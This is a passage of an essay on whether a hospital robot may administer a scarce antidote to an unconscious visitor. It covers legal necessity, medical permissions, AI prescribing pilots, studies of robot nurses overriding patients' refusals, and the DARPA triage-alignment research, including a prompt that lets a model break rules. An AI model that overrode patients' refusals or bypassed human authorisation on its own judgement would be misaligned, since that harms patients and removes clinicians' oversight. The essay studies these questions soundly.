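| Imminent danger | Whether someone is on the floor, moves or answers | Whether he is ill, from what, and how long he has |
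| No one to ask | Whom it called and how long they took to answer | How long to wait, and whose answer counts |
| Least intrusion | Which responses it has available | Whether a milder one would be enough |
| Proportion | How many doses it carries and how late it is | Whether the benefit outweighs the loss to others |
| Prompt report | When and where it acted, and what it did | Whether the reasons were good enough |

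The hospital can make some of these judgements in advance. It can decide that a minute without an answer is long enough to wait, and that the robot must always call before it tries anything more intrusive. The robot then only has to check a clock and a list. Proportion is much harder to settle in advance, because the value of the dose to the next patient changes with the stock and with who is on the ward.

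Agency of necessity depends on there being no one to ask, but the family in *Ploof* could use the dock despite a refusal. A hospital should not let its robots act despite a refusal, because there is no benefit in asking the pharmacist if the robot can ignore her answer.

Reporting is the easiest condition for a robot to meet. A pilot in an emergency may have no time to write a report until after landing, but a robot can send its pictures and intended action before it moves, so anyone who sees them in time can stop it.

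## Who may authorise a machine to give medicine

An emergency may excuse forcing open a drug drawer, but the drug may still be the wrong one, and the person giving it may not know how to use it. Hospitals address these risks with four separate permissions: a prescriber orders the drug for the patient, the institution releases it from stock, someone competent gives it, and the patient consents.

When a nurse gives a routine antibiotic, the order, the release of the drug, the person to give it and the patient's consent are all in place, and nobody notices that they are separate. In the corridor, a doctor watching through the robot's camera could order the antidote but might be unable to open the drawer. A pharmacist could release the dose from two floors away but couldn't inject it. A passing nurse could inject it but has no order to follow. Only the visitor could consent, and he is unconscious.

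### Permission before, during and after

People can give some of these permissions at any time, but others only before the drug goes in.

| Permission | In advance | At the time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber's order | A standing order for a described kind of case | An order by phone or video | A signature on an order the doctor has already given aloud |
| Release of the stock | A list of drugs that staff may take in an emergency | A pharmacist unlocks the drawer | The hospital approves the use of its stock |
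| Competence of whoever gives it | Training and a licence, or approval of a device | A qualified person supervises | Not possible |
| Patient's consent | The patient agrees to a treatment plan or an implant | The patient says yes | Not possible |

A robot that gives medicine first and reports later can hope for approval of only part of what it did. The hospital can ratify the use of its own stock because it could have allowed that use beforehand. Later approval can't change whether the person giving the injection knew how to do it. A grateful patient can decide not to complain, and under the German rules on managing another's affairs his approval may settle who pays, but it doesn't mean he agreed to the injection beforehand.

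A robot also cannot hold a nursing licence. In US hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, nurses or other authorised staff must give drugs or supervise their administration. A robot that gave injections would probably need both a qualified supervisor and approval as a medical device.

### Machines that already treat people

The automated external defibrillator (AED), found on the walls of many stations and offices, can shock a heart out of a deadly rhythm. It gives electricity rather than a drug, but it is the most familiar machine that makes a treatment decision about a stranger. After a bystander sticks two pads on the person's chest, the AED analyses the heart's rhythm and charges only if it detects one that a shock might correct. On most models the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock, while fully automatic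 ones warn everyone to stand clear and deliver it themselves.

A bystander decides whom to attach an automated defibrillator to, and the device determines whether a shock is appropriate. Engineers and regulators chose long beforehand which heart rhythms call for a shock and how strong it should be. Whoever installed the device in a public place made it available to anyone who needs it.

Only about 2 per cent of the invented collapse detector's alarms were right. A much larger share of an AED's advice to shock can be right, even if the AED is not much better at telling who needs help. In 1997, an American Heart Association task force recommended that AEDs recognise more than 90 per cent of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm they mainly treat, and correctly withhold a shock from more than 95 per cent of people whose hearts show no electrical activity. Suppose an AED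 only just meets these standards, and one in five people attached to it has fibrillation while the rest have no electrical activity. About 82 per cent of the shocks it advises would then be correct. This share is so much higher than the detector's because bystanders attach the pads only to someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. A wrong shock also does little harm to a person whose heart has already stopped.

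An implanted defibrillator works without a bystander. It monitors the heart all the time and can shock a patient who is awake and talking, but the patient agreed to this before the operation.

Automated insulin pumps give a drug that can kill in overdose, and they adjust the dose all day without anyone approving each change. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and the pump's software predicts future levels and gives more insulin, less, or none. One system, Tandem's Control-IQ, can also add a correction dose up to once an hour when it predicts a level above 180 milligrams per decilitre, and it gives only 60 per cent of the correction it calculates. The software chooses each dose, but the prescriber chose the drug and the main settings beforehand, the manufacturer built in the targets and limits, and the patient agreed to wear the pump and filled it with their own insulin.

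All four permissions were therefore in place before the pump gave its first dose. This is tolerable because the pump's designers and prescriber knew so much in advance. The patient has a confirmed diagnosis, and if one dose is slightly too large, the next reading will show it and the pump can cut back. The antidote, by contrast, would be a single large dose for a stranger whom nobody has examined.

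### Standing orders

A standing order lets nurses treat patients who fit a description without first asking a doctor. For example, it may tell them to give glucose to any patient whose blood sugar falls below a stated level. Doctors decide beforehand on the drug, the dose and who should not receive it, and the nurse decides whether a patient fits the description. Medicare's rules require a hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders to approve such orders and review them regularly. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also promptly sign the order in the patient's record.

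A nurse who follows a standing order still uses her own judgement. She may notice that a low reading came from a faulty meter, or that the patient is already eating, even though the order mentions neither. A robot following the same order would catch only the exceptions written into it, so an order for a robot would have to be longer and cover fewer cases.

The law can authorise everybody in advance. The United Kingdom's Human Medicines Regulations 2012 normally restrict who may inject prescription drugs, but they let anyone inject certain ones to save a life in an emergency. These include adrenaline and several antidotes, such as treatments for cyanide and nerve agents. In the United States, shops have sold naloxone, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, without a prescription since 2023. The scarce drug in the corridor robot's drawer is unlikely to be one that anyone can buy in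 a shop. But if the robot were carrying naloxone, nobody would need to prescribe it, and the remaining questions would be whether the robot could open the drawer and use the spray properly.

### Taking a drug before the pharmacist has checked it

Many wards keep their drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, which normally lets a nurse take only the drugs that a pharmacist has checked for that patient. An override lets the nurse take a drug before the check. The hospital decides beforehand which drugs an override can release, and the nurse decides whether the patient can wait. The cabinet only opens the drawer and records who took what.

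In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ordered a sedative, Versed, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The hospital's automated drug cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, searched for "VE" and did not find Versed. She used the override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vaught missed several warnings, one of them on the vial's cap, and gave the injection. Murphey died the next day. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

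Vaught was licensed to carry out the order from Murphey's doctor, but the order was for a different drug. The override skipped the step that would have tied the drug's release to the order. There was no emergency, since a scan can wait for a pharmacist. Vaught told the state's nursing board that staff were using overrides every day at the time. When overrides are that common, using one no longer alerts anyone that something unusual is happening.

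The Vanderbilt case partly supports using machines. A robot that scanned each vial could keep the drawer shut unless the barcode matched the order, and it would not confuse two names that begin with the same letters. But an emergency override would recreate Vanderbilt's problem if the same software decided both that the situation was urgent and which drug to give, because no separate check would catch its mistake.

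### Blood before the match

Before a transfusion, a laboratory normally tests the patient's blood group and checks that the donor's blood is compatible, which can take most of an hour. A patient who is bleeding heavily may die in that time, so blood banks can release group O red cells, which most people can receive, before the tests are finished. The hospital decides beforehand which blood to keep ready and who may ask for it. In the emergency, the physician judges that waiting would be more dangerous than the small risk of a reaction.

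US rules allow a blood bank to release blood in an emergency before the requesting physician has signed for it. Section 606.160 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the bank's records to include the "signature of requesting physician obtained before or after release". Section 606.151 requires records that justify the emergency action, signed by a physician.

The "requesting" physician has already asked for the blood and only the signature comes late, so this is not ratification, although it resembles it. If a technician sent up blood that nobody had requested and then looked for a doctor to sign for it, the decision would still be the technician's. The rule would be a good model for a robot whose drawer opens when a doctor on the video link says "give it", with the doctor signing once the visitor is stable. It does not support a robot that gives the dose and then asks a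 doctor to approve it.

### Software that writes prescriptions

Of the four permissions, software has come closest to holding the prescriber's. In Utah, a chatbot made by the company Doctronic takes requests to renew prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), it confirms who the patient is, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about their medical history. It can then recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the scheme began in December 2025 with about 190 drugs and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections.

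Utah intends to let the software renew prescriptions without a doctor only at a later stage, although early reports said no doctor would be involved. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve each one. Accounts differ on when this requirement ends. Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the threshold as the first 250 patients.

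The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In about six of every 100 requests, then, the software recommended renewal and the doctor disagreed. When it did not recommend renewal, the doctors thought it too cautious 31 per cent of the time, Origo reported. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. After about three months, the state's AI office wrote that it knew of no serious safety incident and that none of the reported disagreements carried more than a minor-to-moderate risk.

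A renewal can be unsafe because of something that happened after the first prescription. Alan Smith, a family doctor who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Associated Press that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In March 2026, eleven members of the board asked the state to halt the scheme. The state kept it going but removed some drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. In May, the state's AI office examined in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the software should have to see a patient's existing health record.

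In October, Utah went further and let an app from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for acne. The app scores photographs of the patient's face and chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' in weekly reviews afterwards, and at least a tenth of later prescriptions each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says that to move to a phase with less review, the app must agree with the physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a case that it should have passed to a doctor. Doctronic's 91 per cent would not have met that standard, although its drugs are more varied and riskier.

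Withdrawing review in stages like this is a sensible way to grant a standing authorisation, because the software must perform well on real cases before each step, while a doctor can still stop a mistake. A hospital could not easily do the same for the antidote, because it might not treat 500 poisoned visitors in a century, whereas 500 acne cases may take only months.

Utah's three agreements of October 2026 also allow less than "AI prescribing" suggests. The state promised only not to enforce certain rules against the companies and some clinicians who work with them. Holland & Knight point out that the agreements do not protect anyone from being sued, change the standard of care or set aside federal law. Each Nolla prescription still carries a clinician's name. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

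The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or H.R. 238, is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would change federal law to let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state concerned authorises it and the FDA approves, clears or authorises it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. In late August 2026, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the bill's latest step as referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the present term ends in early January 2027.

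Even if the bill passed, it would grant only the first permission. In Utah, a pharmacist still releases the acne cream, and the patient requests, collects and applies it, none of which the visitor in the corridor can do.

### What critical care nurses would allow

Nurses would have to share the third permission with a robot more often than anyone else. Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability*, interviewed 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals in seven online focus groups between April and June 2026. The nurses discussed five scenarios, including one with a robot that gives care and one with a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation.

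The nurses welcomed robots for transport and heavy work, and software for documentation and dose calculations, but they did not want robots to give drugs. One nurse said that a robot should not do so for now, though he might accept it later under his supervision. Another would not let a robot into a patient's room without him, because the patient might be frightened. A third would not trust one with children, because a very small error could kill a child. A nurse who was open to physical help from a robot wanted it to ask first, so that she could answer "Do it" or "Do not do it".

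Their main reason was accountability. One of them said that if a nurse follows a machine's recommendation and the patient comes to harm, the nurse is at fault and can't blame the AI. Another remarked that nurses question even doctors' orders. On this view, nurses check the prescriber's orders as well as carry them out, and a robot that gives whatever the prescriber orders removes that check.

The nurses were mostly predicting how they would feel, since about 92 per cent had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care. Their average age was 28. The scenarios were set in intensive care, where a nurse is usually close by. A nurse who would keep a robot away from her own patient might answer differently about a stranger lying on the floor with nobody nearby. The nurses' views still matter because a hospital would ask them to supervise the robot, and a rule they refused to work with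 would not last long.

### Treating someone who cannot consent

The visitor cannot give the fourth permission, but this does not by itself prevent treatment. Doctors may generally treat an unconscious patient without consent if the treatment cannot wait, nobody entitled to decide for the patient is available, and they have no reason to think the patient would refuse. They may do only what the emergency requires, so a surgeon stopping a haemorrhage may not also remove a harmless mole. The rule is a medical form of necessity and rests on the assumption that most people would want to be saved.

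That assumption fails when the patient has already said otherwise. In Malette v. Shulman (1990), a road accident in Ontario left a woman unconscious and bleeding. A nurse found a card in her purse which stated that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood transfusion in any circumstances. The doctor believed she would die without blood and gave her a transfusion. She recovered, sued him and won 20,000 Canadian dollars. The Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the award, although he had probably saved her life, because the emergency rule applies when the patient's wishes are unknown, and the card had made hers clear.

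A competent adult who is awake can refuse treatment for any reason or none. English law treats people as able to decide if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. An unwise choice doesn't prove that they can't do this, but poisoning may take the ability away. If the visitor half wakes and mumbles "leave me alone", the nurse or doctor who arrives has to work out whether he is exercising his right to refuse or is delirious.

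### When the patient says no

Researchers have run two sets of experiments on how the public thinks a robot should respond to a refusal. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues first interviewed 30 care home residents in Finland, aged 69 to 97. An anthropologist read them a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, and many were so concerned about the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought it would be worse for a human nurse to do this, because she would know what she was doing. Others pointed out that a human nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient.

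Laakasuo and colleagues then ran four main experiments with a similar story, set in 2035. A doctor tells a human or robot nurse to make sure that a patient takes a drug, but the patient refuses. The nurse has information suggesting that the drug is not strictly necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor. Participants rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7, with higher scores for greater approval.

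| Participants | What else varied | Rating of the robot for forcing the drug, compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library | Nothing | 0.97 lower |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 lower if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 visitors to a library | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 lower if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was human or an AI | Lower, with no sign that the kind of doctor changed the gap |

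When the nurse respected the refusal, people judged the robot and the human about equally. They therefore objected to a robot using force, rather than simply disliking robots that make decisions. In an odd exception to the preference for disobedience, people in the second experiment thought slightly better of an incompetent human nurse who obeyed the order to force the drug than of one who disobeyed. They may not have trusted her to overrule a doctor. They did not make the same exception for an incompetent robot.

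Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders to uphold principles such as personal autonomy. The patient in the story could manage without the drug, which makes that preference easy to hold. If the patient would have died within an hour without it, some participants might have wanted the robot to obey. An earlier study by Vanderelst and Willems, which they cite, gives some reason to expect this, because people's objections to a care robot overriding a patient varied with how serious the illness was.

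Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, removed the use of force from the story. Their 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, each read one of eight versions. A patient at home, with no cognitive problems, refuses an unpleasant medicine. A nurse called Lena, human or robot, explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then either respects the refusal or says she does not accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine.

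| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Lena respects the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People again preferred the nurse who respected the refusal, but this time they accepted the robot's conduct as readily as the human's. The use of force may explain the difference between the two studies, because a patient can still ignore a robot that only insists. The studies also differed in country, language and recruitment method, so this is only a likely explanation. People held the human nurse, Lena, more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30), whichever decision the nurse made.

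People found the insistent nurse less acceptable and much colder, yet slightly more competent and trustworthy, by about a quarter to a third of a point. A company that tuned a robot to win patients' trust could therefore end up with one that argues with them, but the patient's right to refuse does not depend on which manner scores better.

A robot can take a patient's refusal seriously without judging whether it is wise. Susan and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist, programmed a small humanoid robot to remind patients to take their medicine. According to AZoRobotics, the robot weighs the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's choice, and backs off when the risk is low, as with a painkiller. Under the Andersons' approach, the robot tells a doctor or another overseer when the risk is high, and never forces the patient to take anything.

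The same approach would suit the corridor case if the visitor wakes and pushes the robot away. The robot should treat any "no" as binding on itself, even one that sounds confused, and tell the nurse on her way what he said. He is entitled to refuse if he is competent. If the poison has impaired his judgment, the nurse can find that out when she arrives, and the robot's mistake will have delayed his treatment by the minutes it took her to get there.

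## Using scarce supplies that others may need

Suppose the visitor does not push the robot away, and the antidote is the right drug for him. The drawer still holds the only two doses, and no more are due for days, so if the robot gives him one, another patient may die for lack of it. Nobody knows who that patient would be, and she may not have been poisoned yet.

A patient who will arrive on Thursday can't object to a choice made on Tuesday, and no doctor can see that she is sicker than the visitor, as one could if she were lying next to him. She may never learn that the hospital once had a dose for her. The loss is also easy to miss afterwards, because people can see that the robot helped the visitor recover, while a death on Thursday looks like the result of an unlucky shortage. The people who might die in Ashrafian's longer war were also not there to object.

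### Four ways to share out too little

Most planners for shortages start by trying to save as many lives as possible. If there are only two doses, and one patient needs both to survive while two others need one each, treating the two saves an extra person while counting everyone equally. The philosopher John Taurek rejected this reasoning in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, one person needs the whole supply of a drug and five others need a fifth of it each. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths, so the five together do not stand to lose more than the one, and he would toss a coin to decide. Few people accept his conclusion, but more worry that patients with poorer odds, including many old and disabled people, will always be passed over, and that doctors' estimates of those odds may be wrong or prejudiced.

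One approach is to treat the worst off first. In the United States, for example, a liver for transplant goes largely to whoever is likely to die soonest without one. But a very ill patient may gain little from a treatment that would have cured someone else. The rule is also hard to apply over time, since a person who is healthy now may be the worst off two days later.

First come, first served requires no forecasts or comparisons between people, and it spares staff from taking a treatment away from someone who has already started it. But it favours people who live nearby or hear the news early. In the corridor, it puts the visitor ahead of anyone who is not yet ill, though ward staff could argue that the ward has the earlier claim because it ordered the doses before he arrived.

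A plain lottery gives everyone the same chance and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores differences that most people think matter, such as one patient being twice as likely to benefit. In 2020 UPMC, a hospital group based in Pittsburgh, used a weighted lottery to share out remdesivir, then a scarce treatment for Covid-19. The hospitals set the basic odds by estimating how many patients would need the drug while the supply lasted, so people who were not yet ill also had a chance of getting it. A robot could similarly draw lots between the visitor and a possible later patient, but it would need an estimate of how likely a later patient was.

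The four principles can give different answers about the same dose, and sensor readings cannot determine which is right. In a care home example, Frasheri and colleagues have the staff and robots negotiate over who gets medicine when it runs short, but they leave open which patient has priority. They add that if the negotiators cannot agree, no patient gets the medicine, which is worse than following any of the four principles. A hospital therefore benefits from choosing a principle beforehand, even an imperfect one.

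### The person in view

In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the urge to save an identifiable person from death with little regard to cost. People will spend millions to dig out a trapped miner but object to spending less on roof supports that would save more miners in future. Anyone who sees the visitor feels the same urge to help him.

One defence of the rule is that the visitor faces the whole danger now, while each person in the town has only a tiny chance of being the patient who later goes without. Most of them might accept that chance in return for the same help if they collapsed. Another defence is that people value living in a community where nobody leaves a dying person without help, and they would lose that if hospitals taught their staff to do so.

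The main objection to the rule is that visibility is a matter of luck. The later patient will also be a particular person with a family when she arrives, and she will bear the whole loss. The rule also favours people who attract attention. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, has rejected the rule. Australia's equivalent committee for medicines takes it into account in exceptional cases, for instance when a few patients have a severe disease and no other treatment.

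The objection looks stronger for a drug than for money. A health service that overspends on one rescue can sometimes find more money, but nobody can get a third dose on Thursday. The rule can still reasonably break a tie. It is also a good reason never to leave the visitor alone, since staying with him uses up nothing the ward will need.

A robot can have the same bias without feeling sympathy. If its software scores harm only to whoever is nearby, as the software in Winfield's rescue robot did, the score will include harm to the visitor but not to a patient who needs the supplies later. The designers have to include that patient deliberately.

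### Why someone else decides

Crisis standards of care are the rules that hospitals follow when they cannot treat everyone in the usual way. Under many of them, someone other than the treating doctor decides who gets a scarce treatment. New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in a pandemic give that decision to a triage officer or committee with no responsibility for the patient's care. The treating doctor supplies the clinical facts, and the triage officer ranks the patients. If patients rank equally and there are too few ventilators, the guidelines call for random selection.

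There are several reasons to have a triage officer, rather than the treating doctor, decide who gets a ventilator. A doctor owes her own patient loyalty and should not have to weigh his life against a stranger's. She also sees only part of the hospital, whereas the triage officer knows how many ventilators remain and who else needs one. One person applying one rule also treats similar patients more consistently than twenty doctors would. However, a triage officer works from a summary and may miss something obvious at the bedside.

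The justification about loyalty doesn't apply to a robot, which has no patient of its own. The other justifications still apply because a robot sees even less of the hospital than a doctor does, and a hospital may have twenty robots. A robot beside the visitor is therefore well placed to do the treating doctor's part by sending pictures and reporting his breathing rate and whether he answers. An on-call pharmacist who can see the stock and the ward's orders could act as the triage officer.

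Decisions about treating a poisoning may not be able to wait an hour, as ventilator decisions often can. The triage officer can instead decide in advance, for example, that the last dose may be released only for a confirmed case. Declared crises are rare, and an ordinary shortage of one antidote would not normally trigger crisis standards, so the hospital would have to adopt this arrangement itself.

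### What it is worth to keep a dose

The triage officer needs an estimate of a dose's holding value, which is the expected benefit of keeping it for a later patient. The earlier comparison of acting and asking left this value out.

Some invented figures show how to work it out. A correct dose raises the visitor's chance of survival by 0.5, or 50 percentage points. If he has some other illness, the dose lowers it by 0.1. The robot is 40 per cent sure that he has the right kind of poisoning, perhaps because there is an empty bottle beside him. (A collapse alone would justify much less confidence.) If the robot gives the dose, the expected gain to the visitor is:

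0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14

Each later patient gains 0.6, slightly more than the visitor, because the ward would treat them sooner. Patients arrive at random, and on average one comes before the next delivery, though the actual number may be higher or lower. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random arrivals, gives the following chances.

| Later patients before resupply | Chance | If the robot has used one of two doses | If the robot has used the only dose |
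|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Nobody goes without | Nobody goes without |
| One | 37% | Nobody goes without | One more patient goes without |
| Two or more | 26% | One more patient goes without | One more patient goes without |

The second dose matters only if at least two patients come, and a single dose matters if anyone comes. In general, if the drawer holds k doses, the cost of using one is:

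H(k) = b × P(N ≥ k)

Here b is the gain to a later patient and N is the number who arrive. Using one of two doses reduces the expected gain to later patients by 0.6 × 0.264, or about 0.16. Using the only dose reduces it by 0.6 × 0.632, or about 0.38.

A robot acting alone should therefore keep both doses, because a gain of 0.14 is less than a loss of 0.16. A clinician who examines the visitor and confirms the poisoning expects a gain of 0.5, so she should give him a dose even if it is the last one. She faces the same shortage as the robot, and her decision differs only because she knows what is wrong with him.

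Fetching the clinician is therefore well worthwhile. There is a 40 per cent chance that she will confirm the poisoning, and with two doses available each confirmation is worth 0.5 − 0.16, or 0.34. This makes calling her worth about 0.14 if she comes at once, whereas giving the dose without her is slightly worse than doing nothing. If she is slow to arrive, treatment is still worthwhile with two doses as long as about a third of its benefit survives the wait, or about three-quarters if there is only one dose.

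### Changing the figures

The robot is 40 per cent sure, just short of the 43 per cent at which using one of the two doses would break even. If the ward had only one dose, the robot would have to be about 80 per cent sure to justify using it. Below about 17 per cent, the dose would be more likely to hurt the visitor than help him, so the robot should keep it even if the ward had plenty more.

The number of patients the hospital expects matters just as much.

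| Later patients expected | Cost of using one of two doses | Cost of using the only dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

With 0.1 patients expected, a gain of 0.14 would justify using even the only dose, and two doses would hardly count as scarce. With two patients expected, even the clinician should keep the last dose, because the gain from using it now is 0.5 and the expected gain from keeping it is 0.52. She would have to withhold the drug from a man she could probably save, to keep it for somebody who might not come. Many people who accept the arithmetic at the top of the table would reject it in this case, and the rule of rescue is one way to explain why.

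The right decision also depends on how soon the next delivery is due. Suppose deliveries come every ten days and poisonings are equally likely on any day. Just after a delivery, the hospital expects an average of one patient before the next, and halfway through it expects half a patient. On the first day the robot should keep both doses, but by the third day it should give one to an identical visitor if both doses remain. A fixed rule would ignore this change, but the robot would need a reliable delivery date to calculate it.

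Poisonings also tend to come in clusters, because several people eat the same meal or breathe the same fumes. The Poisson model does not account for this. Evidence that the visitor has been poisoned can therefore also be evidence that others will need the antidote. If others are on their way, each dose will almost certainly be needed, and the expected loss to others from giving him one would rise towards 0.6, more than the 0.5 he would gain. A clinician can ask who was with him, which helps in deciding how to use the stock as well as how to treat him.

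### When the doses already have names on them

So far both doses have been general stock. Suppose instead that the ward ordered them for two patients who will certainly need them before the next delivery. Because that need is certain, the loss from using either dose is the full 0.6. The robot's 0.14 is far below that, and the clinician's 0.5 also falls short.

If only one dose is assigned to a patient, the other is effectively the last dose in general stock, so the penalty for using it is 0.38, not 0.16. A robot that only counted the doses in its drawer would wrongly apply the 0.16 penalty. The clinician could still use the unassigned dose.

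A name on a label may be out of date. If the named patient has improved and the chance that she will need the drug has dropped to 70 per cent, the expected loss from using her dose is 0.42, which is less than the clinician's gain. The two are equal when the chance is about 83 per cent. So somebody should telephone the ward, where staff will have more current information. The named patient can also be asked whether she would give up the dose, unlike a future patient who has not yet fallen ill. Frasheri and colleagues mention that a patient in a shortage may refuse a medicine so that someone else can have it.

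The rule of rescue also carries less weight when the patients are named, because each side then has an identifiable person. The remaining gap of 0.1 comes almost entirely from the visitor having collapsed in a corridor, where help takes longer. A supporter of lotteries could reasonably say that this gap is too small to settle who lives, and that the ward's prior claim is a better reason than the arithmetic for it to keep its doses.

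### What the sum leaves out

The calculation adds up gains in survival regardless of who receives them. If the threshold depended on the robot's confidence, the robot would also give fewer doses to people its sensors read badly. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate on darker skin, so a robot that relied on one might be less sure about some visitors with darker skin than about others who were just as ill.

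Promises about supplies also matter, because people act on them. Once the pharmacy has told the ward that two doses are coming, a doctor may keep a patient there instead of sending her to another hospital. If only one dose arrives, the patient may have lost both the drug and the chance to get it elsewhere. So a robot that diverts a dose should tell the ward immediately, while there is still time to look for another.

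The example also leaves out who owns the antidote. The hospital may have borrowed it from a regional reserve on condition that it be used for certain patients, and compensation could come too late to help them.

The largest omission may be the effect on how staff treat the stock afterwards. If nurses learn that robots give away what they carry, wards may start to keep private reserves. Suppose two wards each expect an average of 0.5 patients before the next delivery. If they share two doses, about 0.10 patients on average will go without. If each ward keeps one dose to itself, that average roughly doubles to 0.21. Refusing to give a dose can also damage trust, since a difference of 0.02 would not comfort relatives who learned that a visitor had died beside a robot carrying the antidote.

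### In the Moment

The hospital can settle some of these matters by writing a rule. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has instead tried giving an algorithm the priorities of a particular person. Its In the Moment programme deals with battlefield triage, where experts disagree and no answer is plainly right. According to DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), the programme aims to develop algorithms that people trust to make such decisions independently.

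DARPA (2022) announced a plan to put trusted people through difficult scenarios, record the attributes behind their choices, and then test how closely an algorithm matched them in the same scenarios. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the resulting alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust. DARPA (2023) planned to start with small units in harsh conditions and then move to mass casualties. Kitware, one of the developers, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cyber security and to delegation with no human in the loop.

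In Kitware's algorithm, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute and gives its reasons. A simple distance calculation, not the model, then selects the patient by finding the option closest to the chosen person's profile. Developers can also steer a model through its instructions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) includes a prompt for "low protocol focus", which allows the model to break a rule if following it seems likely to give a worse result. A few sentences in a prompt can therefore determine whether a triage model treats a rule about supplies as binding.

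One of the attributes in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025), called VoL, closely matches the dispute between saving the most lives and treating the worst off. A medic who scores high on VoL would treat several moderately injured people instead of one severely injured person if more would survive, while a medic who scores low would use scarce supplies on the most critical patient.

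Cohn and colleagues tested whether people trust a decision-maker that shares their priorities. Participants saw its choices without being told whether it was a human or a machine. In a dry run with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust. The researchers then shortened the scenarios, added injury severity scores and changed how they trained the algorithms. In the next study, alignment predicted trust for VoL but not for a second attribute, which concerned patients' later quality of life. After the researchers recalculated the scores with a new method, alignment predicted trust for both. They devised that method after seeing the weaker result, so the quality-of-life finding needs confirming with new participants.

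The later paper *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, added an attribute even closer to the antidote problem. "Search or Stay" measures how willing a medic is to leave current patients to look for others in a mass casualty incident. The other three attributes were the weight given to a patient's blame for the situation, to membership of the medic's own unit, and to the medic's own safety. Among 64 military medical staff, alignment correlated with trust (r = 0.23 across several attributes), accounting for about 5 per cent of the differences in trust. When they had to choose between the aligned algorithm and an unaligned baseline, participants preferred the aligned one 85 per cent of the time, but they were not given the option of keeping the decision themselves.

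These results concern trust, and a medic may trust a machine because it shares her mistakes. A medic who favours her own unit would presumably prefer an algorithm that did the same, but a wounded prisoner would not. In a hospital, the approach could also make the visitor's chances depend on whose profile the robot had loaded that night. Triage officers exist to remove that kind of variation, so a hospital would do better to align all its robots with one published policy. The attributes could still help show a committee where its members disagree before they write the policy.

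### How AI models share out treatments

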